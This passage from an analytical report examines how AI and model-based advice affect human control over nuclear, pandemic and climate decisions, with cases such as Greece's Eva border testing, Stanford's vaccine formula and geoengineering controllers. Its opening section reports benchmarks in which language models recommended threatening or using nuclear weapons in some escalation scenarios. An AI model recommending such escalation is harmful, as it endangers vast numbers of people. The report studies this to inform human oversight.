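A much larger test produced more restrained answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which actions eight models recommended in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half of the scenarios were crises that could escalate. Changing the country and the wording turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM,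 both Chinese models. Nearly all of those GLM answers were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

Models in Payne's games were trying to win over many turns, while those in the benchmark recommended a single step. That probably explains part of the gap, and suggests that nobody should quote either set of figures as the rate at which AI chooses nuclear weapons. Small changes in the scenario or prompt can also affect how often models choose them. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had nine models play the last round of a scripted game, varying only the language of the prompt. They report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning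 in Japanese than in English.

Jensen and colleagues got the same answer from all five identical runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, which may be their most practical finding for an adviser. An aide who asks once and puts the answer in a brief would give the president one of several recommendations that the same model might have made, with no sign in the brief that the answer could have been different.

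These games had no human players, so they don't measure whether people would follow the advice. If r is the chance that a model recommends a disastrous step and f is the chance that a leader follows such a recommendation, the chance that a leader takes a disastrous step on the model's advice is r × f. With r at 20 per cent, that risk is 0.2 per cent if leaders follow bad advice once in a hundred times and 10 per cent if they follow it half the time. The games provide some evidence about r, though under artificial conditions. The Israeli experiments on targeting are better evidence about f, and their participants were more reluctant to approve strikes when software recommended them.

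The games also need a human comparison. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's NC3 chose a nuclear attack. People also use nuclear weapons in games, although no government has used them since 1945. To measure deference, researchers would have to give such groups a model's advice, make some of it plainly wrong, and compare their decisions with those of groups without a model.

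### When the information is accurate

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that AI in nuclear decisions can be dangerous even when the machine makes no mistake, though much of the case against it assumes one. They start from psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. A leader can know that a strike would kill a million people without grasping what that means. Vivid, immediate goals such as saving troops then crowd out distant effects such as ruined harvests and famine.

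In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support was 31.6 per cent for the smaller strike and 27.6 per cent for the larger, although the larger would kill 20 times as many civilians.

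When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger, which would kill 2 million people, fell to 5.1 per cent. But the share who chose some nuclear option rose to 40 per cent, and most of them chose the strike that would kill 100,000, which looked moderate by comparison. Everyone had accurate casualty figures throughout, so better information would not have prevented either result.

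Slovic and Lin worry that AI would add to these weaknesses by sending leaders more warnings and reports than they can digest. In an exercise they imagine, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects that the other side is preparing something. Each statement is true, and the danger comes from how people interpret it under pressure.

The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so its link to AI is an inference. The results are most relevant to which options a president is shown. A program that generates a wider range of strikes could make a nuclear attack more likely without recommending one, by placing a smaller strike beside a larger one. Human staff could do the same, and military planners have prepared lists of options for presidents for decades. Software would make it easier to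 lengthen those lists during a crisis. It could also show the number of deaths in ways that reduce numbing, though nobody has tested this on leaders.

### What better warning could do

There is still a serious case for using AI in early warning. It could compare far more sensor data than a duty team can, recognise harmless causes of alerts, such as sunlight on clouds, and detect real attacks sooner. Despite his concerns, Shanahan accepts that better early warning could make nuclear relations more stable. If software cut the assessment of a land-based attack from six minutes to two, the president could have four more minutes to think. In a submarine attack, where the whole process has to fit into seven minutes, the same reduction would give the president five minutes instead of one.

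Fewer false alarms are an obvious gain, but they also change how people should respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises one false alarm every ten years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is one in a million on a calm day and one in a thousand on a day of acute crisis. If a is the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

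0.99a ÷ (0.99a + f(1 − a))

| | Chance that an alarm is real, calm day | Chance that an alarm is real, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 10 years | 0.4% | 78% |
| One false alarm in 100 years | 3.5% | 97% |

An officer who is as sceptical as Petrov and assumes that an alarm is false would almost always be right in peacetime with either system, but much less often in a crisis.

A president who should launch only when more than 95 per cent sure of an attack would wait after an alarm from the older system during a crisis, because the alarm would not provide that much certainty. An alarm from the better system would. The better system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but a president who reasons correctly may now act on one. Improving a warning system can therefore make it more dangerous, because its alarms become credible enough to act on, even if nobody is biased.

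An independent sensor largely removes this danger. Suppose a ground radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of false alarms. If the better system reports an attack during a crisis and the radar shows nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 97 to about 27 per cent, far below the threshold. This calculation holds only if the radar's errors are independent of the satellites', which is unlikely if one program interprets both. The 1979 alarm came from the computers that displayed the warning, so adding sensors that fed those computers would not have stopped it.

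Training such software is also difficult. Developers would have to rely on simulations, missile tests and false alarms, but in a real war an enemy might jam sensors or feed them false data.

Better detection can also undermine the stability it is meant to create. Software similar to that used to track missiles in flight may also find submarines and mobile launchers, and Shanahan warns that a state that fears for its hidden forces has more reason to strike first. Its rival then has less warning time, and better warning systems cannot fix the cause.

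The optimistic case is therefore strongest for software that speeds up analysis of data from one kind of sensor without affecting the others. Ground radars detect a missile only once it has risen above their horizon, minutes after satellites do. If faster analysis of satellite data saves four minutes, a president could use that time to wait for the radar data.

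## Pandemic decisions

A government facing a pandemic has far more time than a president facing a missile alert, but it has to make many more decisions, some within hours and others over weeks. Analysts first try to detect the outbreak by screening news and health reports every day. Modellers forecast how fast the disease will spread. Ministers then choose measures such as closing schools or borders, while officials and hospital managers share out tests, beds and vaccines.

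| Step | Example from Covid-19 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | British scientists agree on a common view | Up to two days for the agreement |
| Measures | Wales starts a short lockdown after advice to tighten its rules | 18 days |
| Travel rules | Greece demands a negative test from one country's travellers | A week's notice |
| Tests | Greece chooses which arrivals to test | Every morning |
| Vaccines | A Californian hospital gets its first doses and plans to use them | The next day |

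The experiments on deference apply better to daily decisions, such as screening reports and allocating tests, than to a cabinet considering its first lockdown.

### Greece's border tests

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one in six arriving households. From August until around the end of October, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Eva's designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how the system worked.

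Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. Eva sorted them into types, mostly by country and occasionally by region, and estimated what share of each type was infected. Small samples were a problem, because two positives in a hundred tests may be chance. Eva therefore blended each type's own results with the average for all types. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, the designers give a formula that amounts to

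estimate = (S × average + n × own rate) ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of recent tests on that type, and S sets how many tests it takes to outweigh the average. Suppose S is 300, the average is 0.2 per cent, and 2 per cent of tests are positive in each of two countries. The country with 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.65 per cent, while the one with 3,000 tests gets 1.8 per cent.

Each morning Eva gave most of the tests to the traveler types with the highest estimated infection rates. It also reserved some for types with few recent results, because an outbreak in the countries they came from could otherwise have gone unnoticed. The results came back within two days and changed the next allocations.

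Eva's designers estimated that in August and September it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing guided by the figures that countries published on cases, deaths or positive tests. In October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio to random testing fell to 1.36.

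Officials set the number of tests for each port, and the program chose which travellers to test without anyone approving each choice. Border agents could also test people on their own initiative, but did so for only 0.6 per cent of arrivals. Officials had openly delegated the selection, and each mistake did little harm, since most travellers went untested anyway.

Officials made the more consequential decision of whether Greece would "grey-list" a country, which required its travellers to bring a negative test and reduced travel from there by about 39 per cent. Eva suggested candidates, and an estimate above 0.5 per cent typically started a discussion, but the Covid-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided. They declined to set a fixed cut-off because they wanted to weigh other factors. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer, but the number of candidates that officials turned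 down would be better evidence of how much control they had.

Other evidence suggests that officials examined the system's output. Bastani and colleagues write that some of their partners at first thought it wasteful to test low-risk travellers just to gather data. The designers responded by adding a chart to officials' dashboards that showed how uncertain each estimate was. They also rejected a popular machine-learning method because its results would have been impossible to explain. When they added one positive case from one country to that method's data, its estimates for individual countries changed by anywhere from an 81 per cent fall to a 504 per cent rise.

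Eva is good evidence that a government can delegate a small, repeated decision and keep control of a larger one. It is weaker evidence about lockdowns, because no lockdown model can be corrected with thousands of test results a day.

### Stanford's first vaccines

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 vaccine doses. The formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who treated many of the Covid-19 patients (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020). It also selected some senior doctors who were working from home.

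A chief resident explained in an email that residents had no assigned "location" to enter into the vaccine allocation calculation and that their youth lowered their priority further, according to Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*.

Counting the selected staff by job would have exposed the error within minutes. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* put the workforce at more than 35,000. A lottery for the 5,000 doses among 35,000 people would have given the 1,300 residents and fellows about 186 doses, and more if fewer staff were eligible for the first round.

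In a letter to Stanford's leaders, quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the chief residents wrote that they understood the error in the vaccine plan "was identified on Tuesday" and that a decision was then made not to revise the plan before its release that Thursday. If they were right, the managers knew about the problem and went ahead because of a choice they made in the week the vaccine was due, rather than simply because they trusted the formula.

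The mistake became public because the people it harmed worked in the same building and could compare notes within hours. About a hundred of them protested on the Friday morning at what should have been a celebration of the first vaccinations. "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," a manager told them, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Managers were blaming the machine for a plan they had released, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. Stanford apologised the same day, and soon dropped the formula and gave residents more doses. One resident told The Stanford Daily that residents, senior doctors and department chairs had all been left out of the decision.

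Few errors in pandemic decisions would surface quickly. People who lose their income because of a needless airport closure don't share a workplace and have no list of cases to compare, so they are less likely to discover the error.

### Britain in March 2020

Ministers can depend on models they do not understand even when no AI is involved. In Britain, several university teams modelled the epidemic. A committee compared their results and passed them to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. SAGE's two chairs then briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

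The modellers were slow to study lockdown, the measure that the government eventually chose. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that they spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling committee, said that the government had not explained its aims and that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model", openDemocracy reported. People who write a brief without machine help can therefore leave out an option because they guess that their readers will not accept it.

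The scientists also made mistakes. They underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, later said they had been "wrong" to think that restrictions short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave, the BBC reported.

By 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as previously estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling which estimated that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by July.

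Even that conclusion relies on a model from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, whose work had also informed the government's decisions in 2020. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the Inquiry presented speculation as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Heneghan is not neutral either, since he was among the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020.

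SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling committee, objected that this gave policymakers "an overly limited set of options". Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister given several opinions would ask the top advisers which to believe, and end up relying on one person. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry mostly agreed with Van-Tam, but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and to explain its doubts.

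Johnson often struggled to understand the advice. In July 2020, four months after a decision that had depended on how fast cases were doubling, Vallance noted in his diary that the "PM struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Other ministers lacked confidence in their grasp of technical material. They fell short of the competence that meaningful human control requires.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers in the UK sometimes rejected scientists' advice or were slow to act on it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government lifted most of England's restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and imposed only weak restrictions that autumn despite warnings. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October to tighten its rules but did not start its short lockdown until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks of restrictions when their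 advisers wanted six, although the Inquiry found no evidence that the ministers had ever asked to see the scientific papers.

These cases show that leaders who cannot follow technical advice may still refuse it, at least when it is costly and unpopular. Frequent refusals are therefore poor evidence of good judgement. British ministers avoided responsibility in a different way, by saying that they were "following the science". A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called the phrase unhelpful because it obscured the fact that politicians decide and scientists only advise. Ministers could just as easily avoid responsibility by saying that they were following a software recommendation.

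### What health agencies use now

AI has made the most progress in detecting outbreaks, the first step in the chain. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that helps health agencies search large volumes of public information for signs of a threat in near real time. More than 110 member states and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. The EIOS newsletter reported that a new version with AI features reached users in September 2025.

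The main danger is an error of omission. If the software ranks a report of a few odd pneumonia cases too low, an analyst may never open it, and no minister will learn that there was a decision to make. Analysts may make fewer such errors than the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment because they have more time and can read other sources. No published study appears to have measured how often analysts miss a threat that the software ranks low.

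Software that recommends measures is less advanced. In 2020, *From Prediction to Prescription* described an AI system that proposed restrictions for individual countries, but called it a "promising demonstration" that needed better data. Researchers have since used similar methods to compare school closures and vaccine plans in simulated epidemics. In October 2025, the WHO presented a prototype "Decision Support Pandemic Simulator" (*Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype*, 2025). A working version could give software a larger role in choosing measures.

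The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found no lockdown or travel restriction that relied solely on reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind Eva. A minister could still have signed a measure recommended by software without thinking, since that measure would not count as relying solely on software. But no inquiry or study has documented such a case in pandemic policy, so the risk remains an inference from other fields.

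### Why a minister might stop checking

An epidemic punishes delay because cases grow exponentially. If they double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d).

| Delay | Cases double every 3 days | Cases double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 1.5% more | 0.7% more |
| 2 days | 59% more | 26% more |
| 7 days | 5 times as many | 2.2 times as many |
| 10 days | 10 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

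Britain locked down ten days after 13 March. Medley estimated that reaching a scientific consensus took at most two days, which the Inquiry thought worthwhile. In the invented case, the careful minister spent an hour and a half on her checks, which would have allowed at most about 1.5 per cent more cases. Exponential growth is a good reason not to wait a week for better data, but it doesn't justify approving a closure within a minute. The danger is that officials who have learned to fear delay will treat a short check as if it were a week's wait.

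Early data are also poor, so there is little to check a recommendation against, yet software can turn them into a precise-looking score. In the months before Eva started, more than half of the daily testing figures from countries that sent travellers to Greece were missing, and Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths to correct earlier totals. Bastani and colleagues found that models using only such published figures did barely better than a coin toss at identifying which countries' travellers were high-risk.

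A new pathogen is unfamiliar by definition, so a system trained on influenza or Covid-19 may have an excellent record and still be wrong about a virus that spreads mainly among children or before symptoms appear. Eva coped with a new virus by testing travellers to collect its own data, but a government cannot impose lockdowns on a few regions each morning to measure their effects.

Officials' ability to challenge a machine's recommendation may depend on staffing. Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency had less capacity in early 2020 than during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and the country had no pandemic modelling of its own because, a senior official suggested, it "hadn't been needed". Such a government would gain the most from good software but would also have the fewest people able to notice its errors.

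### What works against erosion

Competing models make it harder to approve a forecast without thinking, because somebody has to explain why they differ. Britain had several modelling teams, but two of them dominated the committee, according to one of its members. Scotland at first scaled down a model from Imperial College, and Wales calculated its figures as about 5 per cent of the UK estimates, so for a time three governments shared the same errors. If many health ministries adopted the same AI system, they would all share its errors.

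Public argument also helps, though nuclear alerts leave no time for it. Outside scientists criticised the British government's advice throughout the pandemic, and Johnson invited both opponents of new restrictions and Sweden's state epidemiologist to put their case. But critics can test a recommendation only if they can see the data and assumptions behind it, and a government that bought its software from a private company might keep both secret.

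Most measures can also be reversed. A minister can reopen an airport the next day, but cannot recover the lost income or undo the infections that a late closure allowed. Being able to reverse a measure makes it reasonable to act on weak evidence, provided that someone checks the evidence afterwards and the minister revisits the decision.

Finally, officials can apply lessons from one wave of a pandemic to the next. When the Delta variant appeared in 2021, all four governments in the UK delayed their plans to relax restrictions, which the Inquiry credits to lessons from earlier lockdowns. Presidents don't get a second nuclear alert a few months after the first to apply what they learned. However, if AI software gives sound recommendations during the first wave, a government could stop checking them, and a new variant could then make the software's past record a poor guide to its accuracy.

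## Climate decisions

A president would have minutes to judge a missile warning, but a government that sets a carbon price or plans its sea defences can take years. It has time to question any single recommendation, so control over climate policy is more likely to erode through long dependence on models whose assumptions nobody re-examines. When a disaster threatens, however, forecasters, local officials and dam operators have only days or hours to act, and AI has already changed their work.

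### AI weather forecasts

Conventional and AI weather models both start from current conditions. A conventional model solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while an AI model predicts what comes next using patterns it learned from decades of past weather.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, began operating an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed the physics-based model by up to 20 per cent on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. In July, ECMWF added a set of 51 slightly different AI forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the AI model's medium-range errors were 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics-based model's for most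 variables.

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live forecasting in the 2025 season. Its forecasters write an official forecast every six hours after comparing many models, now including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors in the predicted position of Atlantic storms, converted here to kilometres.

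| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km |
| Official forecast, made by people | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km |
| GFS, the main US physics-based model | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km |

The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts, so the official forecast's small lead at that range is weak evidence that it was more accurate. DeepMind moved further ahead in 2026. Through early September, its track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 per cent at five days, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

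The forecasters did better on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in a day. From 2023 to 2025 they detected more of these cases than the models available to them. But two of those three seasons came before the DeepMind model was in use, so the comparison may be out of date.

### Record-breaking weather

Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast heatwaves hotter than any in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models that give a single forecast with ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast. The AI models were better on ordinary days but worse on record heat, cold and wind. They predicted too few records, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

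Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison is unfair. Developers train such AI models to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40. The average, 39, is below the record, although there is an even chance of breaking it. A physics-based run isn't pushed towards the average and may show 42.

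Wessel and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, but only 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, though the AI models still scored better on measures that also took account of the forecasts' probabilities.

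This is good evidence that AI models do not necessarily fail to forecast unfamiliar heat. But it covers only temperature in a single year, and the results were less reassuring at individual weather stations, where about half of all records were hotter than anything the AI models had forecast. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether such models can predict unprecedented rainfall or tropical cyclones.

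### What forecasters still decide

Hurricane Isaias was a public test of how forecasters use these models. In October 2026, the physics-based models put its track further west than the AI models did. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) described this disagreement and explained that the official track leaned towards DeepMind's model and a weighted blend of models because they had performed best that year. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reported that the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, where DeepMind's model had predicted from the start. DeepMind's model was less accurate than the official forecast on the storm's strength.

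The forecasters relied heavily on a machine, but they did more than formally approve its output. They had rival forecasts and measurements from aircraft inside the storm, and they published their reasons. They also learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 alone. A nuclear warning officer has no comparable way to learn how far to trust a system.

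Even so, the pressure to defer to models is growing. Copying DeepMind's forecasts would have reduced the average error of the official three-day track forecasts in 2025 by 28 kilometres. Lowry, a former adviser to the center, explains that forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency. A model's track can swing every few hours, and officials cannot order, cancel and reorder an evacuation each time. Favouring consistency is sensible, but software could also smooth out the swings, so this may not remain a human task.

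The physics-based models are an important check on the AI ones. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the two kinds of model make different types of errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to go wrong on the same events as one another. A weather service that dropped its physics-based models to save money would therefore lose a check on these shared errors as well as a fallback. Most AI models still take their starting conditions from physics-based systems, so the two are not fully independent.

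Human forecasters have a clearer advantage in predicting floods. Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, compared machine-learning models with the system used by a river forecast centre for California and Nevada, where experts adjust a conventional model's output. The study covered 50 locations over about ten years, according to Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*. The centre's system generally did better up to four days ahead, even though the machine-learning models had the actual weather and the forecasters had only predictions of it. The machine-learning models could do better at very short range. Because the study compared whole systems, it does not show how much of the advantage came from the forecasters rather than the conventional model.

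A dam operator has to decide how to act on such a forecast. Releasing water before a storm makes room for floodwater but wastes water if the storm misses. *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operation*, by Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, describes operators balancing water supply, flood prevention and dam safety within days or hours. Water Power Magazine's *How advanced hydrological forecasting helped manage the Pacific Northwest floods* reports that during the December 2025 floods, operators combined forecasts from HydroForecast, a commercial product, with other data and kept revising their plans.

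Software that predicts how much water will flow into a reservoir leaves the operator to weigh the risk of flood against the risk of drought. If the software also recommended how much water to release, its developers would first have to decide how much drought risk to accept to avoid a flood, and the operator would see only the recommended volume.

### The social cost of carbon

Climate economics has involved value judgements of this kind for decades, without AI. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments can use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. To calculate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a little extra carbon dioxide. They take the difference in damage for each future year, convert it to today's value, add up the results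 and divide the total by the number of extra tonnes.

The conversion uses a discount rate, the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate r, damage D that occurs t years from now counts today as

D ÷ (1 + r)^t

Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so much of the damage comes late and estimates of it depend heavily on the discount rate, r. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published estimates of the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020, using three values of r.

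| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | EPA's social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 |
| 2% | $138 | $190 |
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 |

(The EPA's discount rates start at these percentages and vary over time, while the middle column uses fixed rates.) A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a tonne would pass at a discount rate of 2 per cent and fail at 2.5 per cent, even though the climate science is the same. A minister who is told only that "benefits exceed costs by $40 a tonne" cannot see that the rule would fail if the rate were half a percentage point higher.

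Economists often build the rate from two parts:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth in income per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. The remaining term, ρ, discounts future people's welfare because it comes later. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent, because he thought it wrong to count people for less because of when they are born. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, used 1.5 per cent, to match the returns that people demand on their savings. Nordhaus's method also involves a value judgement, though its use of market data makes it look more neutral. Market rates reflect how people trade off their own income over time, and his method applies them to people not yet born.

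An assumption such as the discount rate can go unexamined for a long time. In 2003, federal guidance told US agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent in most analyses, and it stayed in force for twenty years, although interest rates fell for much of that time. Thousands of officials could approve analyses based on those rates without considering whether the rates were right.

But American politicians have also shown that they can take control of the number rather than merely ratify what a model produces. The first Trump administration used the same family of models as its predecessor but counted only damage within the United States, and got a figure of about $1 to $7. In 2021 the Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide and adopted an interim figure of $51. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the estimates.

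### Controllers for cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering offers the clearest example of a climate decision that people might hand to an algorithm. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. For instance, aircraft could release sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it forms reflective particles. No government operates such a programme, and the control algorithms described here have run only in climate simulations.

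In 2017, Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues simulated the years 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Their targets were to keep the planet's average temperature, and the temperature differences between the northern and southern hemispheres and between the equator and the poles, at 2020 levels. After each simulated year, an algorithm compared the temperatures with the targets and set the next year's injections at four latitudes.

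The algorithm is a feedback controller, like a more elaborate thermostat, and involves no AI. In simplified form, with a single target, its rule is

next year's injection = planned amount + a × latest error + b × sum of all errors so far

where an error is the measured temperature minus the target. Suppose a is 10 million tonnes per degree and b is 5 million. If the planet is 0.1 degrees too warm, the controller adds 1.5 million tonnes to the plan. If it is still 0.1 degrees too warm a year later, the addition rises to 2 million. The last term keeps growing until the error disappears, so the controller can correct a plan that was too weak from the start.

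| People set | The algorithm sets |
|---|---|
| Whether to start or stop | The total injection each year |
| The temperature targets | How to divide it among the latitudes |
| The latitudes and altitudes available | |
| How strongly to respond to errors (a and b) | |

The controller met its targets, but by the last year this required 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, around three times what Mount Pinatubo released in its 1991 eruption. Nobody chose that amount, which followed from the targets, the emissions and the simulated climate's response. If the amount had risen evenly over 80 years, it would have grown by about 0.6 million tonnes each year, so an official asked to approve the annual change would have seen only a small adjustment.

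The targets also covered only yearly average temperatures, so the controller cooled summers too much and winters too little. There was no target for rainfall, which declined. A government whose farmers depend on the monsoon might have chosen different targets, but it could do so only before the programme began or by reopening the targets later.

Feedback offers protection against mistakes in a model. In an earlier experiment, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues designed a strategy in one climate model and ran it in another, which stood in for the real world. Yearly corrections kept the temperature on target even though the second model responded differently. A recommendation to launch missiles or close airports has no such mechanism. But a feedback controller corrects only the errors it measures, and natural swings such as El Niño would make it hard to tell from one year's temperature whether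 the last adjustment had been right.

### The cost of stopping

Refusing a single adjustment would have little effect on warming. If officials repeated last year's injection instead of increasing it, they would allow roughly an eightieth of the warming that the programme was meant to prevent over the century. Stopping altogether could cause rapid warming, because the particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two while the carbon dioxide remains. In simulations of a sudden stop, much of the offset warming returns within a decade or two, which climate scientists call termination shock. If the programme had been offsetting one degree, the planet could warm several times faster than it does now, giving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt.

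The danger of rapid warming if the programme stopped would make it harder to refuse the controller's recommendations each year, as the hidden warming grew. A government could cancel the programme in its first year with little harm. Forty years later, an official who suspected a serious fault in the controller would have to weigh that suspicion against the near certainty of rapid warming. Even with full legal authority and months to decide, the official might still conclude that approval was the safest choice.

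Termination shock also changes which kind of human involvement is safer. Requiring a signature before anything happens usually protects against a machine's mistakes, but a signature missed during a war or political crisis could ground the aircraft. Designers would therefore have a good reason to let injections continue unless someone objects, which would move officials from in the loop to on the loop. They could keep officials in the loop by having the aircraft repeat last year's amount until a person approves a change.

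Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people exaggerate the risk of a sudden stop. Governments could keep spare aircraft in several countries, and after an interruption they would have months to resume before much warming returned. They could also wind a programme down over decades. These are good reasons to think termination shock is avoidable. But spare aircraft would only keep the programme running, which doesn't help an official who thinks the controller is wrong. A slow wind-down would help that official if the fault didn't need to be fixed sooner.

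### Too little use of models

A critic could say that this is the wrong problem to worry about, because governments have ignored climate models far more often than they have followed them. In 2025, decades after economists began recommending carbon prices, the World Bank found that they covered only about 28 per cent of global emissions. A politician who rejects an estimate without understanding it also lacks meaningful control, but the remedy for that is to use expert models more.

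The erosion argument largely fails for long-term climate policy. It depends on officials following recommendations because doing so usually works. In climate policy, the recommended measures are often costly and unpopular, their benefits come after the next election, and outside experts have years to criticise the models. Human control could still erode in a narrower way, since officials may stop examining assumptions such as the discount rate even while their leaders argue about the result.

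The argument is stronger for warnings, where reliance on AI has grown within two seasons and has mostly been justified so far. If performance declines in routine cases, people should notice, because forecasts are frequent and can soon be checked against the weather. A decline would be harder to detect for rare storms unlike any before.

The concern is strongest for geoengineering, and the critic's point offers little reassurance there. A government that had ignored advice to cut emissions would need larger injections of particles to hold the same temperature. Those particles would be masking more warming, so officials would be less free to refuse the controller's recommendations.

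## How to detect that control is eroding

If officials approved a geoengineering controller's settings every year for forty years, the approval record would look the same whether they had examined every recommendation or none. An inspector needs a measurement that would differ between those two cases, preferably one that changes years before officials approve a serious mistake.

### Why approval rates mislead

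Most offices can already count overrides, the recommendations that people refuse or change, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose a system is right 98 per cent of the time, and two reviewers each handle 10,000 of its recommendations and approve 98 per cent of them. One reads carefully and refuses exactly the 200 that are wrong, while the other refuses one in fifty at random without reading any, and so catches about 2 per cent of the errors.

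| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused, out of 200 | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Right recommendations refused, out of 9,800 | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 0% |
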